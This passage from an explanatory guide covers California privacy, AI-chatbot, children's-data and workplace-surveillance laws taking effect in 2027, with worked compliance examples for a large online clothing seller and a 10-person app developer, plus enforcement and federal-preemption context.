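| AB 1609, customer service chatbots | January 1, 2027 | Businesses with over $500 million in national revenue | Public prosecutors | $5,000, then $10,000 per violation | No |
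| AB 1883 and AB 1331, workplace surveillance | January 1, 2027 | Employers of any size | Labor Commissioner, public prosecutors | $500 per violation | Not directly |
| SB 947, automated discipline and dismissal | July 1, 2027 | Employers of any size | Labor Commissioner, public prosecutors | $500 per violation | Not directly |
| AB 2246, children's data | January 1, 2027 | CCPA businesses with services children are likely to use | Attorney General, public prosecutors | $5,000 per child, or $15,000 if intentional | No |
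| AB 1709, feeds and autoplay | January 1, 2027 | Platforms with personalized feeds of user posts | State authorities | $50,000 per affected minor | No |
| SB 1119, companion chatbots | January 1, 2027; many duties July 1 | Chatbot operators | Attorney General, public prosecutors | $5,000 per child, or $15,000 if intentional | Yes, for some safety violations that cause actual harm |
| AB 1159, students' data | January 1, 2027; higher education July 1 | Companies serving schools | Public authorities | In private suits, $500 or actual damages, plus possible punitive damages | Yes, after actual damages |
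| Digital Age Assurance Act (2025) | January 1, 2027; existing devices and apps July 1 | Makers of operating systems, app stores and apps | Attorney General | $2,500 per child, or $7,500 if intentional | No |

Both SB 1119 and AB 1159 let individuals sue, although WilmerHale describes SB 1119 as the only new law that does. According to Orrick's tracker, a suit under SB 1119 requires that the child lost more than $1,000 or suffered "serious emotional distress".

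The penalties do not closely match the seriousness of the harm. A large company could owe $10,000 for making a customer wait too long for a human agent, but only a $500 penalty for letting software dismiss an employee. The total for a dismissal could be higher, since a court can add punitive damages and attorney's fees.

### A clothing seller's work before January 1

Suppose a company sells clothes only online and earns $600 million a year, all of it in the United States. It has 900 employees in California, buys data about its customers, and runs an app that many teenagers use. It uses an AI assistant to answer customers' questions and software to score warehouse staff. The company does not resell the data it buys, so it is not a data broker.

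A seller with a customer database has to extend its deletion process to the tables where it keeps bought data, which it could previously exclude. It also needs a suppression list that it checks before loading each new file. Its contract with the data supplier should require a consistent identifier, such as an email address, in every file so that the seller can match people to the list.

The seller also needs a web form. Under the text of SB 923 on CalMatters, the lighter rule for online-only businesses applies only to people with whom a business has a direct relationship. The seller has no such relationship with people who appear in files it bought but have never shopped there. The ordinary rule, which requires a toll-free number, seems to apply to them, so adding a phone line is the safer choice.

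**The opt-out system.** AB 566 requires browsers to include a setting that sends opt-out signals. The setting must be easy to find and use, but it does not have to be on by default. The browser maker is not liable if a website ignores the signal.

The clothing seller does not make a browser, so AB 566 gives it no new duty. But CalPrivacy's regulations already require it to obey opt-out signals, and it should expect many more of them once every major browser has a setting to send them. It should test whether a signal stops its advertising trackers and, when the customer is logged in, applies to her whole account.

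SB 690 does not require the seller to change anything, but it gives the company's lawyers a reason to sort their pending cases by type of claim and filing date. Engineers can reduce the risk of interception claims by keeping outside trackers from receiving what customers type into the search box or the chat window.

At $600 million, the seller is large enough for AB 1609 to apply to its chat assistant. From January, the seller may not present the assistant as human, and it must disclose that the assistant is artificial if a reasonable customer might be misled. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) also requires a simple way to ask for a person during business hours, such as typing "agent".

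Once a customer asks for a person, the company must make a good-faith effort to connect her within 15 minutes or give her an appointment within one business day. It must also try to keep any later wait under 15 minutes and the total under an hour. These limits do not cover emails, web forms or voicemail. A company with no phone service on January 1, 2027 does not have to start one if customers can promptly reach a person another way.

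This changes the assistant's script, the staff schedule, and the contract with any outside call center. The law protects customers whose account address is in California. The seller could treat only those customers differently, but a single process for everyone would be simpler and would also cover guests who have no account.

The Communications Workers of America sponsored AB 1609, and unions argued that chatbots could displace customer service workers, according to the California Legislature's *AB 1609*. Business groups objected to rigid time limits in an earlier version. The final version addresses much of that objection by treating commercially reasonable standards designed to achieve compliance as a good-faith effort, and by excusing emergencies and circumstances beyond the company's control. But it does not define a violation, so if each customer counts as a separate violation, unlawfully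 leaving 300 people without an agent could cost $2,995,000.

The contract with the company that supplies the assistant should also forbid the supplier from training its own models on customers' chats, and the supplier should use technical controls to block that use. Otherwise, a court that applies the capability test could let a wiretapping suit proceed.

SB 1119 does not apply to a bot used only for customer service, because such a bot is not a companion chatbot. A seller could lose that exclusion if it turned its customer service bot into a personal stylist that remembered teenagers and asked about their day.

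The seller must request an age signal when someone downloads and opens its app. According to EPIC, the signal puts the user in one of four groups: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, or adult. Orrick notes that a developer who receives a signal then counts as knowing the user's age on every version of the service, including the website. If a girl's phone puts her in the 13-to-15 group, the seller can't treat her as an adult when she logs in on a laptop.

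That knowledge affects several other systems. Recommending clothes based on a customer's browsing history is a form of profiling, which AB 2246 restricts by default for everyone under 18. The safest design is to show teenagers the same popular items as everyone else unless they turn on personal recommendations. The seller should also switch off advertising trackers for teenagers and amend its advertising contracts to match.

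The text of AB 2246 on CalMatters uses the CCPA's definitions, so "collecting" personal information includes buying it. The seller does not need to buy a 15-year-old's profile to sell her a jacket, so it should tell its supplier to leave minors out.

The seller must also check before releasing each update that it does not reset anyone's privacy choices. Sourcepoint notes that AB 2561 can cover settings that no privacy law requires, such as a switch for personalized content. AB 1709 should not apply as long as the app recommends products from the seller's own catalog and has no feed of customers' posts.

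The seller has to find out what its managers do with the warehouse software's scores. If they act on the scores without meaningful review, the seller needs an ADMT notice for employees by January 1, and an opt-out or appeal for dismissals. The contract with the software company should require the company to explain how the scores work, because the seller will have to explain them to employees who ask.

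The seller must also turn off any feature that uses AI to judge employees' moods, including in its human customer service agents' software. It must stop handheld scanners from tracking people in the bathroom and give employees somewhere to leave the scanners. At $500 per violation, one violation for each of 900 employees would cost up to $450,000. Under AB 2246, negligent violations affecting 20,000 teenage users could cost up to $100 million. Courts may well impose far less than the maximum, but the difference between the two maximums is a good reason to start with the app.

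### After January 1

By July 1, 2027, the seller must request age signals for copies of the app that people installed and opened before January 1, 2027. SB 947 also takes effect on July 1. The human resources department will need procedures and templates for the human check, employee notice and description of data that the bill requires.

Between January and July, the seller could let software dismiss people if it followed CalPrivacy's rules on notice and appeals. That process would become unlawful in July, so building it would waste money. It makes more sense to introduce SB 947's human check in January.

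The seller must finish risk assessments by December 31, 2027, for covered activities that began before 2026 and are still going on. These activities would probably include sharing data with advertisers and scoring warehouse staff. The seller must submit its first report on the assessments to CalPrivacy by April 1, 2028.

Certification of a cybersecurity audit is also due that day, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency. A company must be audited if its data processing poses a significant security risk. A company of this size meets that test if it handles the personal information of at least 250,000 Californians. Covered companies earning between $50 million and $100 million have until April 2029, and smaller ones have until April 2030. The seller's first audit covers all of 2027, so the report could include a security weakness left unfixed in January 2027.

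### A 10-person app developer

A developer with 10 employees and $2 million in revenue, which does not sell or share users' data, is below the CCPA thresholds. It has no duties under SB 923, AB 2246, AB 566 or the ADMT rules, so it could make a browser without the opt-out signal. It is also far too small for AB 1609 to apply.

A 10-person company still has to request age signals and preserve users' privacy settings, because neither the Digital Age Assurance Act nor AB 2561 has a size threshold. It must also follow the employment laws. CDF Labor Law confirms that SB 947 applies regardless of the number of workers. Following the employment laws should cost the company very little, since its owner probably knows everyone and does not need software to decide whom to dismiss.

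Wiretapping law also covers small companies, so the developer gains SB 690's protection from private pen register suits but still faces interception claims.

The developer's obligations can depend more on its product than its size. If it makes a companion chatbot, it must comply with SB 1119 and obtain an independent child safety audit by January 1, 2029, and at least every two years after that. If it makes a social app with personalized feeds, it may need a separate version for users under 16. Adding an advertising tracker to a popular app could also make the developer a CCPA business, even if its revenue stays at $2 million.

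### Costs and CalPrivacy's workload

The best official estimate of what businesses will spend is for CalPrivacy's regulations. In its economic assessment of the 2024 draft, the agency estimated that the whole package would cost about $3.5 billion in the first year, including about $834 million for the rules on automated decisions. After CalPrivacy narrowed those rules, its staff reduced that part of the estimate to $143 million. Much of the reduction came from covering fewer businesses, so a company that still has to comply cannot expect its own costs to fall by the same proportion.

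The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 923 (Becker)* (2026) estimates the bill's costs to the state but not to businesses. CalPrivacy expected minor costs at first but said that it might need more money for enforcement later. The initial estimate was low because the agency already had more potential investigations than it could handle, so a broader deletion right would probably just add questions to existing cases.

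Consumers sent CalPrivacy about 2,200 complaints in the year to June 2024 and about 4,900 the next year. Most cases settle before formal action. The agency keeps the money from its own cases to pay for its CCPA work, which helps it grow but also gives it a financial reason to prefer cases against large companies.

Its fines on companies other than data brokers have mostly concerned basic failures in handling opt-outs:

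- In March 2025, Honda agreed to pay $632,500. It had demanded too much information from people who wanted to opt out and had shared data with advertising companies without the required contracts.
- In May 2025, the clothing retailer Todd Snyder agreed to pay $345,178. Its opt-out tool had not worked for 40 days, and CalPrivacy did not accept that the outside company running the tool was to blame.
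- In September 2025, Tractor Supply agreed to pay $1.35 million, partly because it had ignored browser opt-out signals and had not told job applicants about their rights.
- In early 2026, the agency fined the school sports company PlayOn $1.1 million and Ford about $376,000.

The Todd Snyder case is the most useful precedent for the clothing seller because it shows that buying a well-known privacy tool is not enough if nobody checks that it works.

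The employment laws depend on the Labor Commissioner for enforcement. In 2024, the State Auditor reported that the office had a backlog of about 47,000 wage claims. An employee unlawfully dismissed through software in July 2027 may therefore wait a long time for a decision, unless a public prosecutor takes the case or the employee can sue under the Private Attorneys General Act.

### Federal action against state AI laws

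President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, but it does not suspend any law in the table. A president cannot repeal a state statute. Blocking one takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation that conflicts with it, or a court ruling.

The order works indirectly, by telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considers too burdensome. It also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with such laws. Its main targets include laws that make AI systems change truthful answers and laws that force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.

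SB 947 and CalPrivacy's ADMT rules are plausible targets of such a lawsuit because they require notices about automated decisions. The federal government would still have to show that the notices are unconstitutional or conflict with federal law. That would be hard to show for a short, factual notice that software played the main part in someone's dismissal. AB 1883 mentions AI directly but restricts what employers may do to their own employees, a subject that states have long regulated.

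The order has much less to do with SB 923, AB 883, SB 690 and AB 2561, which apply whether or not a company uses AI. The order's proposal for a national law would leave states' child safety rules in place, but that exception limits only what the administration asks of Congress and would not stop the Justice Department from suing over a children's law.

Congress could override some of these rules. In 2025 the House passed a 10-year ban on enforcing many state laws on AI and "automated decision systems", but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the budget bill. A new ban with the same wording would probably cover SB 947 and the ADMT rules. It would not affect most of the deletion and data broker rules, but a national privacy law that replaced state laws could override those too.

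In late September, leaders of major AI companies met Trump and endorsed a federal approach based on self-regulation, according to WilmerHale. Voluntary promises do not excuse a company from state law. According to Orrick's tracker, updated on November 10, courts have blocked parts of SB 976, the 2024 law on children's feeds. The tracker shows no such order against AB 2246, AB 1709 or SB 1119. A business that misses the January deadline cannot use the executive order as a defense.
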